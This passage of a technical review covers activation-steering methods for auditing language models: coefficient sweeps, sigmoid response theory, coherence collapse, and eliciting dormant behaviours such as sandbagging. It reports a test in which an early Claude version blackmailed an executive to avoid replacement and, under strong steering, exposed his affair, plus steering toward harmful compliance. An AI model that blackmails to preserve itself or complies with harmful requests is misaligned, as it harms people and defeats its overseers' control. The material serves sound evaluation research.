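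The evaluator can also use many more prompts per cell at this stage. Testing the four suspicious cells on 1,000 new prompts each takes 4,000 runs, compared with 25,600 for the sweep. A cell with a true rate of 2% would then usually have a measured rate between 1% and 3%, which is easy to tell apart from 7%.

The test prompts are fresh only the first time the evaluator uses them. If a disappointing result leads the evaluator to pick another setting and test it on the same prompts, those prompts have become part of the selection. Even a fresh test still has ordinary sampling error. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

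When there are too few prompts for a separate test set, evaluators can split the same data repeatedly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, freeze a shortlist of candidates and divide an evaluation set at random many times. Each time, they use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. They then average the scores over the splits. In their experiments with prompts and programs, the winner's score on the full evaluation set was on average 1 to 3 points above the reference value. Some of that gap arises because the reference averages over the shortlist instead of taking the single best candidate.

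Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, likewise choose the coefficient on separate calibration data and then keep it fixed. When several coefficients score about equally well, they prefer one whose nearby values also score well. This is sensible, because a good result at only one value, such as α = 1.5, is more likely to be a fluke, or at least fragile.

Freezing the setting also lets researchers test whether the effect holds when the prompt changes. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a CAA vector raised the score on a hallucination task from 0.59 to 0.78. When Ding and colleagues added a role-play instruction and kept the coefficient fixed, the score fell to 0.67. Choosing a new coefficient for each kind of prompt could have hidden this drop.

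These precautions matter most when the behaviour is rare. Raj's inflation was only about 0.1 percentage points because the gains were large compared with the noise. Raj also averaged probabilities, which give more information per question than a count of rare events. An evaluator looking for a threat that appears in 2% of free-text answers has neither advantage.

### Choosing the coefficient by coherence

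Raj's rule is to choose the setting with the largest behavioural gain within a limit on damage. Another approach is to hold text quality constant and measure the behaviour at that level. This suits comparisons between steering methods, since a method can otherwise look stronger because its user accepted worse text. The loss of quality can be large. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that average coherence in a Llama 8B model fell from about 4.6 to 2.2 out of 5 under one automatic steering method.

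Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, use binary search to find the coefficient that gives a target level of coherence. They steer at the midpoint of a range from 0 to 10 and have a judge model score the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. If the score is above the target, they repeat the test in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. About ten steps narrow the range to 0.01. They then interpolate between the two tested coefficients whose scores are just above and just below the target.

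Suppose the target is 80. The search might find a coherence of 35 at α = 5, 72 at α = 2.5, 90 at α = 1.25 and 84 at α = 1.875. If the trait score is 50 at α = 1.875 and 62 at α = 2.5, the target lies a third of the way between them, since coherence has to fall by 4 of the 12 points. The interpolated trait score is therefore 54. (The actual search would continue and bring the two settings closer together.)

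Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods for making models sycophantic, evil or prone to hallucination, both at a coherence of 80 and at the coherence that ordinary prompting achieved. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering with a mean-difference vector, as in CAA, gave an average trait score of 46.1 at a coherence of 80 and 28.9 at the coherence of prompting, where prompting itself scored 91.5. Another method, which also steered at a single layer, learned to imitate prompting by varying the strength from token to token. It scored 91.1 at a coherence of 80 and 66.8 at the coherence of prompting.

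The chosen coherence level can reverse the ranking of two methods. In Qwen2.5 7B, the mean-difference vector scored 74.8 at a coherence of 80, while a vector trained to make the desired responses more likely scored 70.9. At the same coherence as prompting, the trained vector led by 52.3 to 34.8. A comparison at one coherence level is therefore fair but incomplete, and it is better to report results for at least two.

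Matching by coherence also largely avoids the winner's curse, because the search doesn't use the trait score to choose the coefficient. The search assumes that coherence falls steadily as steering gets stronger, and it may return the wrong crossing point if coherence dips and recovers. It can also miss a behaviour that appears at a low strength and disappears before coherence falls to 80, so it cannot replace a sweep for finding dormant behaviours.

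The coherence score also depends on how the judge defines coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte's judge gives a score of 100 only to answers with "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". Successful steering toward hallucination could therefore lower the coherence score even if the text reads well, which would make the method look worse on that trait.

### What a published sweep should report

A report should let readers reconstruct the search as well as the winning setting. It should give the source of each vector, every layer and coefficient tested, the relative strengths, the number of prompts per cell, and the rule for choosing the setting, including whether the evaluator fixed that rule in advance. It should also state which data the evaluator used to build the vector, choose the setting and test it. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose one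 strength per method on the full evaluation set for some of their tests, and they acknowledge that this may make the results optimistic.

A study should report held-out results with confidence intervals for the frozen setting, covering both the behaviour and the protected capabilities. It should also include tests on at least one unprotected task and on free text, and count answers that never finish as failures in the published totals. Averages alone can mislead. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, behaviour scores clustered at 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, so an average of 3 would have described almost none of the answers.

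Yang and colleagues argue for publishing the full curve of behavioural effect against side effects, because a single setting can unfairly favour one method over another. A search for dormant behaviours should make the whole map available, including the null cells, where steering produced no detectable change. Without them, a reader who sees one cell with seven hits cannot tell whether it was one of five cells tried or one of 256. Null cells also show whether the effect covers a range of strengths or appears only at an isolated point.

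When a sweep produces no hits at any setting, the number of prompts run per setting determines how informative that result is. No hits in 100 prompts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% at that setting (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 1,000 prompts, the limit falls to about 0.3%. Each setting's coherence score should also be reported, to rule out broken text as the reason for the lack of hits.

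## What shape does the response take as strength rises?

As steering gets stronger, the probability of a particular word can rise and then fall, even while the concept behind it keeps becoming more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this for a simplified language model. Their theory predicts an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve for the concept as a whole. Measured curves often peak, reverse or hardly move instead, and the reason matters when the curve is meant to reveal a dormant behaviour.

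### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified data, every token belongs to exactly one concept. The concepts in the paper's example are lower-case, capital and Greek letters. Each context (the text before the next token) contains tokens from a single concept, although the next token may come from another. A token has one fixed probability after any context from its own concept, and a lower fixed probability after any other context.

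The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to give every token a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model omits attention, later layers and normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that training makes the model's probabilities match the data exactly. They build the steering vector as in CAA, from $q$ positive and $q$ negative contexts.

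They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. Their simplifying assumptions make everything between the steering vector and the logits linear, so the effect of α has an exact formula.

Adding $\alpha v$ to a context's vector adds $\alpha W v$ to its logits. Because $v$ is a difference of averages, $Wv$ is the average logit over the positive contexts $P$ minus the average over the negative contexts $N$. Each logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens in that context, and softmax ignores shared constants. The steered logit of token $z$ is therefore $\log p(z) + \alpha M(z)$, where

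$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\left[\sum_{i\in P}\log p(z \mid c_i) - \sum_{i\in N}\log p(z \mid c_i)\right]$$

and the steered probability is

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

$M(z)$, which the paper calls the token's log-odds, measures how much more likely the token is in the positive examples than in the negative ones. In this model, $M$ is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Each extra unit of α multiplies a token's weight by $e^{M}$, and the denominator then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

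### Why words peak while the concept rises

Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens, and the evaluator steers it toward "evil". The figures are invented.

| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | −1 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| grim | +1 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| murder | +2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
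| grim or murder | | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At α = 2, for example, the three weights are 0.90 × e⁻² = 0.12, 0.09 × e² = 0.67 and 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55. They add up to 1.33, so "grim" has a probability of 0.67 / 1.33 = 0.50.

"Grim" first takes probability from "fine" and then loses it to "murder". The slope of each token's curve shows when this happens:

$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\left(M(z) - \bar{M}_\alpha\right)$$

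Here $\bar{M}_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above this average. The average rises with α because steering moves probability toward tokens with high $M$. In the example it starts at −0.79 and passes 1 at α ≈ 1.73, where the probability of "grim" peaks at about 0.52. Tokens with the highest $M$ always rise, those with the lowest always fall, and every other token has exactly one peak. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it.

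The peak also depends on the prompt. If "murder" started at 0.001 instead of 0.01, with "fine" making up the difference, "grim" would peak at α ≈ 2.5. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that the theory locates the curve for one context at a time and includes no comparison between contexts. Evaluators usually average over many prompts, and when the prompts' curves rise at different strengths, the average rises more gradually than a typical single curve.

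For the concept as a whole, let $F$ be the combined probability of its tokens. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\frac{F}{1-F} = \bar{M}_{\text{target}} - \bar{M}_{\text{other}}$$

where the two terms are the weighted averages of $M$ inside and outside the concept. The right-hand side is always positive, so the target concept can only become more likely. If it were constant, $F$ would follow an exact sigmoid. In the example it grows from 2.1 to nearly 3, which bends the sigmoid slightly.

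Suppose a rare behaviour starts at 0.1% and its log-odds rise by 2 for each unit of α. Its rate will be 0.7% at α = 1, 5% at α = 2, 29% at α = 3 and 75% at α = 4. An evaluator who runs 100 prompts at α = 1 has a nearly even chance of not seeing it, although it is already seven times as common as it was without steering.

The theorem applies to any target concept, however unlikely it was before steering. The theory therefore predicts a smooth S-shaped rise both for a topic that the vector supplies and for a tendency that the model already had, so the shape of the curve can't be used to distinguish the two.

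According to the paper's formula, a non-target concept that contains neither the highest-$M$ nor the lowest-$M$ tokens eventually falls to zero in both directions, possibly after a temporary rise. A side effect could therefore appear at moderate strengths and disappear at higher ones. The accompanying text describes a return to the unsteered value, which doesn't match the proof.

### Small and very large strengths

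The theory also describes what steering does to prediction in general. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, so a higher loss means worse prediction. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that it increases by

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j\left(M\right)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of the data with context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the next tokens in that context. There is no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss. Steering in either direction makes it worse, slowly at first.

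If the model is perfectly trained, the loss added by steering is exactly the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions. It therefore follows the same quadratic law as the small-dose approximation for off-target KL, with the variance of $M$ as the curvature. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* infers that other measures that treat both signs of steering alike probably have zero slope at α = 0. That is a reason to measure the effects of small doses by signed changes in behaviour, which appear at lower strengths.

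For very large strengths, the paper leaves the simplified model and considers a real transformer:

$$\text{logits}(\alpha) \;\to\; \mathrm{LN}(\pm v)\,W^{\top} \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \pm\infty$$

LN, the normalisation step, scales a vector to a standard length. Every later layer normalises its input, so its output stays bounded however large α becomes. The steering vector grows with α and eventually outweighs both the prompt and everything that the later layers add. The final normalisation then leaves little except the direction of $v$, so the prompt no longer affects the output and the loss levels off.

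As strength rises, a real transformer's token probabilities approach fixed values, but unlike in the simplified model, the target concept isn't guaranteed to get all the probability. The S-curve can therefore level off below 1 or turn down before it reaches the limit.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on models ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Their 12 concepts included joy, evil, depression, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and coding. They built each concept's steering vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 neutral or opposite ones, and added it at every position of the prompt.

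The loss curves matched the theory well. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was U-shaped around zero and flat at large strengths in all the models. The paper also reports single-token peaks across models and concepts, but it plots only tokens that were among the eight most likely at α = 200, which is a small and unusual sample of the vocabulary. Those tokens had the most extreme $M$ when steering was at the final layer, but generally not when it was at intermediate layers. At intermediate layers, the theory therefore predicts the shape of the curves correctly but not which words will dominate.

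To measure the concept as a whole, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, or 384 texts per point. Gemma 3 12B then judged whether each text expressed the concept. The curves were mostly sigmoidal, but the appendix describes the prediction only as "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves and often promoted tokens unrelated to the concept. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. In some cases a hyphen or full stop became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the text became incoherent.

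The curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. One likely reason is that no particular set of words marks a lie, whereas "happiness" and "laughter" clearly signal joy. At α = 200, the most likely tokens for lying included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". The lack of characteristic words is a serious limitation for safety evaluations, since deception and sandbagging are more like lying than joy in this respect.

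The judge's instructions also made a sigmoid more likely, because any word linked to the concept was enough for a positive label, even if the text made no sense. A completion that repeated "murder" fifty times would have counted as evil. These curves are therefore good evidence that steering makes the model use more words related to a concept, but weaker evidence that it produces the behaviour.

### The same curve from a different theory

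Better evidence for the sigmoid comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, who derived it from different assumptions. They treat a model's answer as depending on how probable it considers a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. If the model represents that concept as a direction in its activations, adding a multiple $m$ of the direction shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount per unit:

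$$\log\frac{F}{1-F} = a\,m + b$$

The constant $b$ reflects the starting probability, and $a$ reflects the sensitivity to steering. Including example answers that fit the persona in the prompt also raises the log-odds, and this effect adds to that of steering. Eliciting a behaviour should therefore take less steering strength when the prompt already hints at it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. They varied both the steering strength and the number of example answers, from 0 to 128. In Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. The correlation reflects the effects of examples and steering together, so it does not isolate the shape of the steering curve,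 but the plotted curves are close to sigmoids.

The fit holds only for steering strengths between about −3 and 3 for the three darkest personas, and between about −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Outside those ranges, the probability of the persona's answer fell back to 0.5, even when the prompt contained many examples. "Yes" was the persona's answer to half of the questions, so a model that gives every question the same probability of "yes" scores exactly 0.5 on average. A return to chance at high strength in a forced-choice test may therefore show only that the model has stopped using the question.

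Even within the usual range, the curve may not be S-shaped. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that straight lines explained at least 90% of the variation in the curves for all five moral concerns in Llama 3.1 8B. The middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight, so this result is compatible with the theory if the sweep covered only that part. By contrast, the password-locked model's accuracy can jump almost like a step function.

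### Why a measured curve turns down

If a behaviour score covers only part of a concept, competition between tokens can make the score fall as steering gets stronger. In the three-token example, an evaluator who counted only "grim" would find a peak at α = 2 and might conclude that stronger steering suppresses dark language. The same could happen with whole behaviours, for example if extreme flattery replaces mild flattery and the judge looks only for the mild kind. Scoring the wider category removes this kind of peak.

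Broken text is probably a more common cause. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate a model's preference for a concept from its utility, meaning its ability to produce a coherent answer to the task. They assume that the two are independent, so the probability of a usable answer that shows the concept is their product:

$$P(\text{usable and shows concept}) = P(\text{usable}) \times P(\text{shows concept} \mid \text{usable})$$

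Suppose that, at four increasing strengths, the preference is 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, while utility is 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20. Their product is 0.19, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.19. If a judge rejects incoherent answers, the measured response would peak at the third strength, even though the preference keeps rising.

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, Xu and colleagues found that the log-odds of the preference rose linearly at low steering strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. They attribute the decline to activations leaving the region the model normally uses, so that later layers can no longer process them reliably. The levelling-off departs from the straight line in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, but it is consistent with a real transformer's output approaching a fixed value as strength rises.

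Evaluators can check for this cause by reporting the behaviour rate among coherent answers alongside the overall rate. In the invented example, the rate among coherent answers would be 95% at the highest strength. When very few answers are coherent, though, those answers may not be typical, which makes the rate less reliable.

A third possibility is that the model switches to a different behaviour while its text remains fluent. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a case in an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the test, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that another AI system will replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Moderate steering with an "anger" vector increased the rate, but at high strengths the model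 revealed the affair to the whole company instead, which destroyed its leverage. A count of blackmail alone would show a decline, even though the model was still causing harm. (The released version rarely blackmails in this test.)

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found a switch of this kind at the high end of a strength sweep. Steering toward eager tool use worsened performance at intermediate strengths. As strength rose further, the model's formatting became unstable, and then a new, stable behaviour appeared. An evaluator who stopped at the first sign of damage would have missed it. But a behaviour that appears only after output has broken down could be mistaken for a dormant one, because it may come more from the disturbance than from any tendency in the unsteered model.

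Finally, errors by the judge model may distort the curve. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured concept rate rose, dipped and rose again. At the lower strengths, the steered text contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A new judge prompt, with examples of sadness and gibberish that should not count as evil, removed most of the early rise. Of the four judge models the team compared, the three trained to follow instructions gave similar curves, while the fourth, a small base model, was unreliable.

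These causes can produce the same numbers, so an evaluator needs to read outputs from both sides of a peak. If the outputs at strengths above the peak are fluent but no longer show the behaviour, the next step is to find out what replaced it.

### Does the shape differ between models?

A common claim is that some models have a best steering strength, while in others the effect keeps growing until the model breaks. *Same recipe, different curves*, a small 2026 comparison by bamdad using a tool called steerbench, supports this. It is one person's test, with one vector for each combination of model and concept and simple automatic measures of the effect.

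In Qwen2.5 7B, formality peaked at a relative strength of about 0.04 to 0.055, then fell as the text degenerated. In Llama 3.1 8B, it kept rising until the text broke down. The last coherent setting was η = 0.197, about 3.6 times as strong as Qwen's best. Because bamdad counts only coherent settings, both curves may rise and fall in the same way, with coherence failing later in Llama relative to the rise in formality.

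Mistral 7B's formality curve was flat, but the steering vector was too unstable for this to show that the model resists steering. When bamdad rebuilt the vector from different subsets of the examples, it pointed in inconsistent and sometimes nearly opposite directions, with cosine similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. A sentiment vector for the same model was stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, and did steer it. Checking a vector's stability this way takes little effort and should come before any report that a model lacks a dormant behaviour.

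Stronger studies confirm that the useful range differs between models, but they provide less evidence about the shape of the response. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered Gemma and Qwen models against sycophancy and compared the effects with those of ten random vectors. Qwen's curves were steeper, and some settings degraded its text at coefficients of ±500, while Gemma's effect kept growing up to 2,000. These are raw coefficients, so the difference may only reflect scale. The study also excluded settings that degraded the text, and doing so can hide a downturn in the effect.

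*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) tested several steering methods at strengths that earlier work had recommended for each model: 3 to 4 for Mistral 7B, 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 to 16 for Qwen2.5 7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon 7B. The recommended strengths were higher for Qwen than for Llama, the opposite of bamdad's result, although the units are not comparable. Within a single model, the effect of increasing strength also depended on the method. One method's win rate on a test of general answer quality fell sharply in Mistral and Llama as strength increased, while CAA's was more stable and often improved.

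Differences within one model can be just as large. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steering toward autonomy or deference had a growing effect until a sudden collapse, whereas steering toward persistence or careful handling of risk only suppressed the model's usual tendency to ask the user. Neither the vector's length nor the layer's depth predicted which pattern appeared. The paper concludes that coherence depends on the vector's direction as well as the steering strength. This is plausible, but one of the paper's comparisons is weak evidence for it. At a multiplier of 3, the autonomy vector was safe and the deference vector was not, but the deference vector was also 2.7 times as long.

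In Raj's sweep, the usable range also depended on the model, behaviour, direction and layer. With this much variation within each model, testing one or two concepts cannot show that a response shape is characteristic of an architecture. A convincing test would need many behaviours per model, vectors that stay stable when rebuilt, strength measured as η, and results from strengths beyond the point where coherence fails.

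For a practical search, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest α before the model clearly degenerates, for example when a few tokens take most of the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. Below that limit, the evaluator chooses α under a loss budget, much as Raj did. This is better than stopping at the first peak, which may reflect a single word or a judge's mistake. But the evaluator has to find the limit again for each model, layer and direction, and outputs from a few settings beyond it are worth reading in case the text becomes fluent again.

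## When does stronger steering ruin the output?

A small increase in strength can turn readable answers into broken text, so a behaviour that steering had just elicited is no longer counted. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3.5 27B in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They steered the model toward complying with harmful requests by adding vectors at each of the first 16 layers, taken from a copy they had fine-tuned on insecure code. The model answered the same 313 requests at five coefficients. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model rated it harmful and scored its coherence above 50 out of 100.

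| α | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers | Share of all 313 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | at least 27 | 27 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | at least 117 | 117 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

(Cao and colleagues show the coherent answers at α = 2 and 2.5 only in a graph. The table gives the minimum, since every misaligned answer is also coherent.)

The misalignment rate is close to zero at both ends of the strength range. At α = 1, every answer was readable and only one was harmful, so the true rate at that strength is probably below about 1.5%. At α = 5, the rate is low because the model had almost stopped producing readable answers, not because it had become safe again. None of the four readable answers was harmful, but a sample that small is compatible with a rate of up to about 53% among readable answers.

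The fall from α = 2.5 to 3 has the same cause. Only 63 answers at α = 3 were coherent, so the number of harmful answers would have dropped from 117 even if all 63 had been harmful; 40 of them (63%) were. For one request, the output at α = 3 began with the same formatting marker four times, and at α = 5 it began with a line-break tag and end-of-text markers. Neither output is a refusal, but both lower the misalignment rate as a refusal would.

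The peak is also easy to miss. An evaluator who tested only α = 1, 3 and 5 would have reported a maximum of 13% instead of 37%. The coefficients don't carry over to other set-ups, because steering at 16 layers adds up in the residual stream, and the same α at one layer would have a much weaker effect.

### How the text breaks down

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tracked how output breaks down under stronger steering on a realistic task. They had 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise conversations, news articles and scientific papers, and steered the summaries for topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity with coefficients from −5 to 5.

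They describe two stages of decline as steering gets stronger. In the first, the summary still reads well, but the model invents facts that suit the vector, such as good news that isn't in the article. This happened more with sentiment than with readability, presumably because simpler wording needs no new facts. In the second, the model repeats words associated with the vector and no longer forms sentences. Quality fell substantially at strengths beyond ±2 in all the models, though less in the larger ones.

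The first stage is more troubling for an audit because a steered model may also be inventing its account of its hidden goals, and a reader often has no source to check that account against, as they would with a summary.

Toxicity steering degraded the text at the lowest strengths. In Llama 3 8B, summaries steered for sentiment kept their quality at coefficients between about −1.5 and 1.5. With the toxicity vector, quality dropped sharply beyond 1, but toxic language appeared only from about 2, so no coefficient gave fluent toxic text. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which is likely, although news summaries also rarely call for toxic language. When they added a prompt that encouraged toxicity, Llama 3B produced toxic summaries at moderate coefficients without the text breaking down completely. Such a prompt may help an evaluator elicit a behaviour, but the result is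 weaker evidence that the model tends towards that behaviour, because the prompt encouraged it.

Off-target changes were otherwise limited. In Qwen 32B, toxicity steering made the summaries more negative, but sentiment steering hardly changed their toxicity.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "repetitive" collapse, with output such as "contentment contentment", from "explosive" collapse, in which the text becomes unpredictable and words from other languages appear. A model may also fail to stop, so that its answer runs on until it reaches the token limit. In the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for very large strengths, the prompt no longer has any effect, so one would expect output near that limit to ignore the question.

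Drift from the subject is harder to attribute to steering, because unsteered models drift too. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a study of long-form fiction, a judge model classed 50% of passages as degenerate without steering, 44% with prompting alone and 65% with steering at a fixed strength, about 15 percentage points more than without steering. Narrative drift was common under every method, whereas incoherence rose most under fixed-strength steering.

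### Coherence scores and their cut-offs

Simple automatic measures can miss a collapse in the output. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, a tenfold increase in steering strength raised GPT-2's perplexity from 29.8 to 52.1, as expected for worse text. But perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6 in the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, because the model repeated words, which made its output easy to predict.

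Classifiers for the target behaviour can also fail. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that automated safety classifiers may count repeated words or stray punctuation as successful steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which switched models from English to Chinese, measured the repetition rate at each layer and strength because repeated Chinese words also score as Chinese.

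Most studies therefore ask a judge model to score coherence from 0 to 100. On a widely used scale, 0 means the text is not valid English, 50 means it is confused or rambling, and 100 means it shows no confusion, even if the answer is wrong. Judges apply such scales fairly consistently. When *ORBIT* (2026) had a second judge from another model family rescore its outputs, the two sets of coherence scores correlated at 0.86.

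The prompt's wording can still affect the coherence score. Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt counts hallucinations against coherence, but *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses a version that does not. The invented facts in Braun and colleagues' first stage could therefore lower the score under the first prompt but not the second.

The cut-off can then decide which strength looks best. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 answers at each of three strengths and counts those that are both harmful and coherent enough (the figures are invented):

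| Coherence cut-off | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 | Apparent best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 50 | 60 | α = 4 |
| 50 | 28 | 42 | 30 | α = 3 |
| 80 | 25 | 18 | 5 | α = 2 |

Published rules for judging coherence vary. Cao and colleagues apply a cut-off of 50 to each answer. *Beyond Linear Steering* sets the cut-off between 30 and 60 and rejects a coefficient if more than one of 20 answers falls below it. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses no cut-off and averages the concept and coherence scores. Under that rule, a setting that scores 95 for concept and 45 for coherence (average 70) beats one that scores 60 and 78 (average 69), even though much of the first setting's text may be rambling. For dormant behaviours, it is safer to report the count at two or three cut-offs and to keep the concept and coherence scores separate.

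Average coherence scores can also be misleading. At α = 3, Cao and colleagues' model averaged only 26, but a fifth of its answers passed the cut-off of 50.

Coherence is also a weak guide to capability. *Mind the Performance Gap* compared the two on multiple-choice questions that two Llama models answered with written reasoning. The least coherent answers were correct 30–35% of the time and the most coherent 70–90%, but the correlation across individual answers was only about 0.3. An evaluator looking for a withheld capability therefore can't assume that a model that writes fluently has kept its knowledge.

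### A sweep of fixed and token-dependent steering

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested whether steering only the tokens that need it avoids the collapse. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts telling them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back toward honesty or compassion. A classifier trained on examples of both behaviours supplied the steering direction and a boundary $m$ between the two sides. For a token with coordinate $\rho$ along the direction, the three methods give a new coordinate of

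$$\text{fixed: } \rho + \alpha\Delta \qquad \text{target: } \mu + \alpha\sigma \;\text{ if } \rho < m \qquad \text{mirror: } \rho + 2\alpha(m - \rho) \;\text{ if } \rho < m$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two sides, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates on the desired side. The target and mirror methods leave tokens above the boundary alone. With invented values of $m$ = 0, $\Delta$ = 10, $\mu$ = 5 and $\sigma$ = 1, three tokens would move as follows:

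| Original coordinate | Fixed, α = 2 | Target, α = 24 | Mirror, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 16 | 29 | 20 |
| −1 | 19 | 29 | 5 |
| 3 | 23 | 3 | 3 |

The target method resembles a reference graft with an added condition. A target 24 standard deviations above the mean is less extreme than it sounds, because $\sigma$ is calculated from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens.

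For each method, Herbster and colleagues chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of the coherence of the model under a benign prompt. These are the results for Llama when they steered every token, including the prompt:

| Setting | Honesty / coherence | MMLU change | Compassion / coherence | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt, unsteered | 93 / 95 | – | 81 / 94 | – |
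| Malicious prompt, unsteered | 24 / 94 | – | 25 / 88 | – |
| Fixed | 75 / 89 | about −13 | 78 / 87 | about −7 |
| Target | 77 / 87 | −16 | 75 / 91 | −4 |
| Mirror | 62 / 89 | −3 | 71 / 95 | 0 |

The cut-off affects the ranking here too. For compassion, the 90% rule requires a coherence of about 85, and the fixed method has the highest trait score. A 95% rule would require about 89, which would exclude the fixed method's setting and leave the target method ahead. If steering had to match the benign prompt's coherence of 94, only the mirror setting would remain.

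The target and mirror methods stayed coherent at every coefficient (α) tested, while the fixed method's coherence collapsed at high values. In the compassion test on Llama, the fixed method's average response grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at α = 4 and above. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so most of these answers were probably cut off. Response length stayed stable under honesty steering, and the fixed method did not lengthen Qwen's answers, so failure to stop is not a reliable warning sign of incoherence.

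Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, measured how unlikely the steered text was under the unsteered model with the benign prompt. On Llama, it was lowest near the chosen settings for the target and mirror methods, and for the fixed method in the compassion test. It probably fell at first because steering removed the dismissive or dishonest replies, which are unlikely under a benign prompt. In the honesty test, the fixed method's cross-entropy rose at higher coefficients. On Qwen, the target and mirror methods stayed well above the benign baseline. The measure covers only the first 50 tokens, so it would not detect a loop that starts later.

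Steering can also cause damage that appears only in longer conversations. In ten-turn conversations with distressed users, the share of repeated four-word sequences within Llama's replies rose from about 4% to 18% under the fixed method but stayed stable under the mirror method.

These results show a wider range of usable coefficients, but part of the gain comes from how α is scaled. For the target and mirror methods, the size of the change to the activations stayed nearly the same as α increased, so a sweep from 1 to 4 tests a much narrower range of changes than it does for the fixed method. The advantage is also less clear when the methods are compared at equal effect. On Llama, the fixed and target methods reached almost the same honesty, and the target method lost slightly more MMLU accuracy because many ordinary tokens fell below the honesty boundary and were steered unnecessarily. On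 Qwen, the fixed method reached an honesty score of 80, against 66 for target and 54 for mirror, with coherence of 92 or 93 for all three.

### What the remedies gain at equal effect

If a remedy damages the output less but also produces less of the behaviour, it may be no better than using a smaller steering coefficient. Many tests of remedies do not rule this out.

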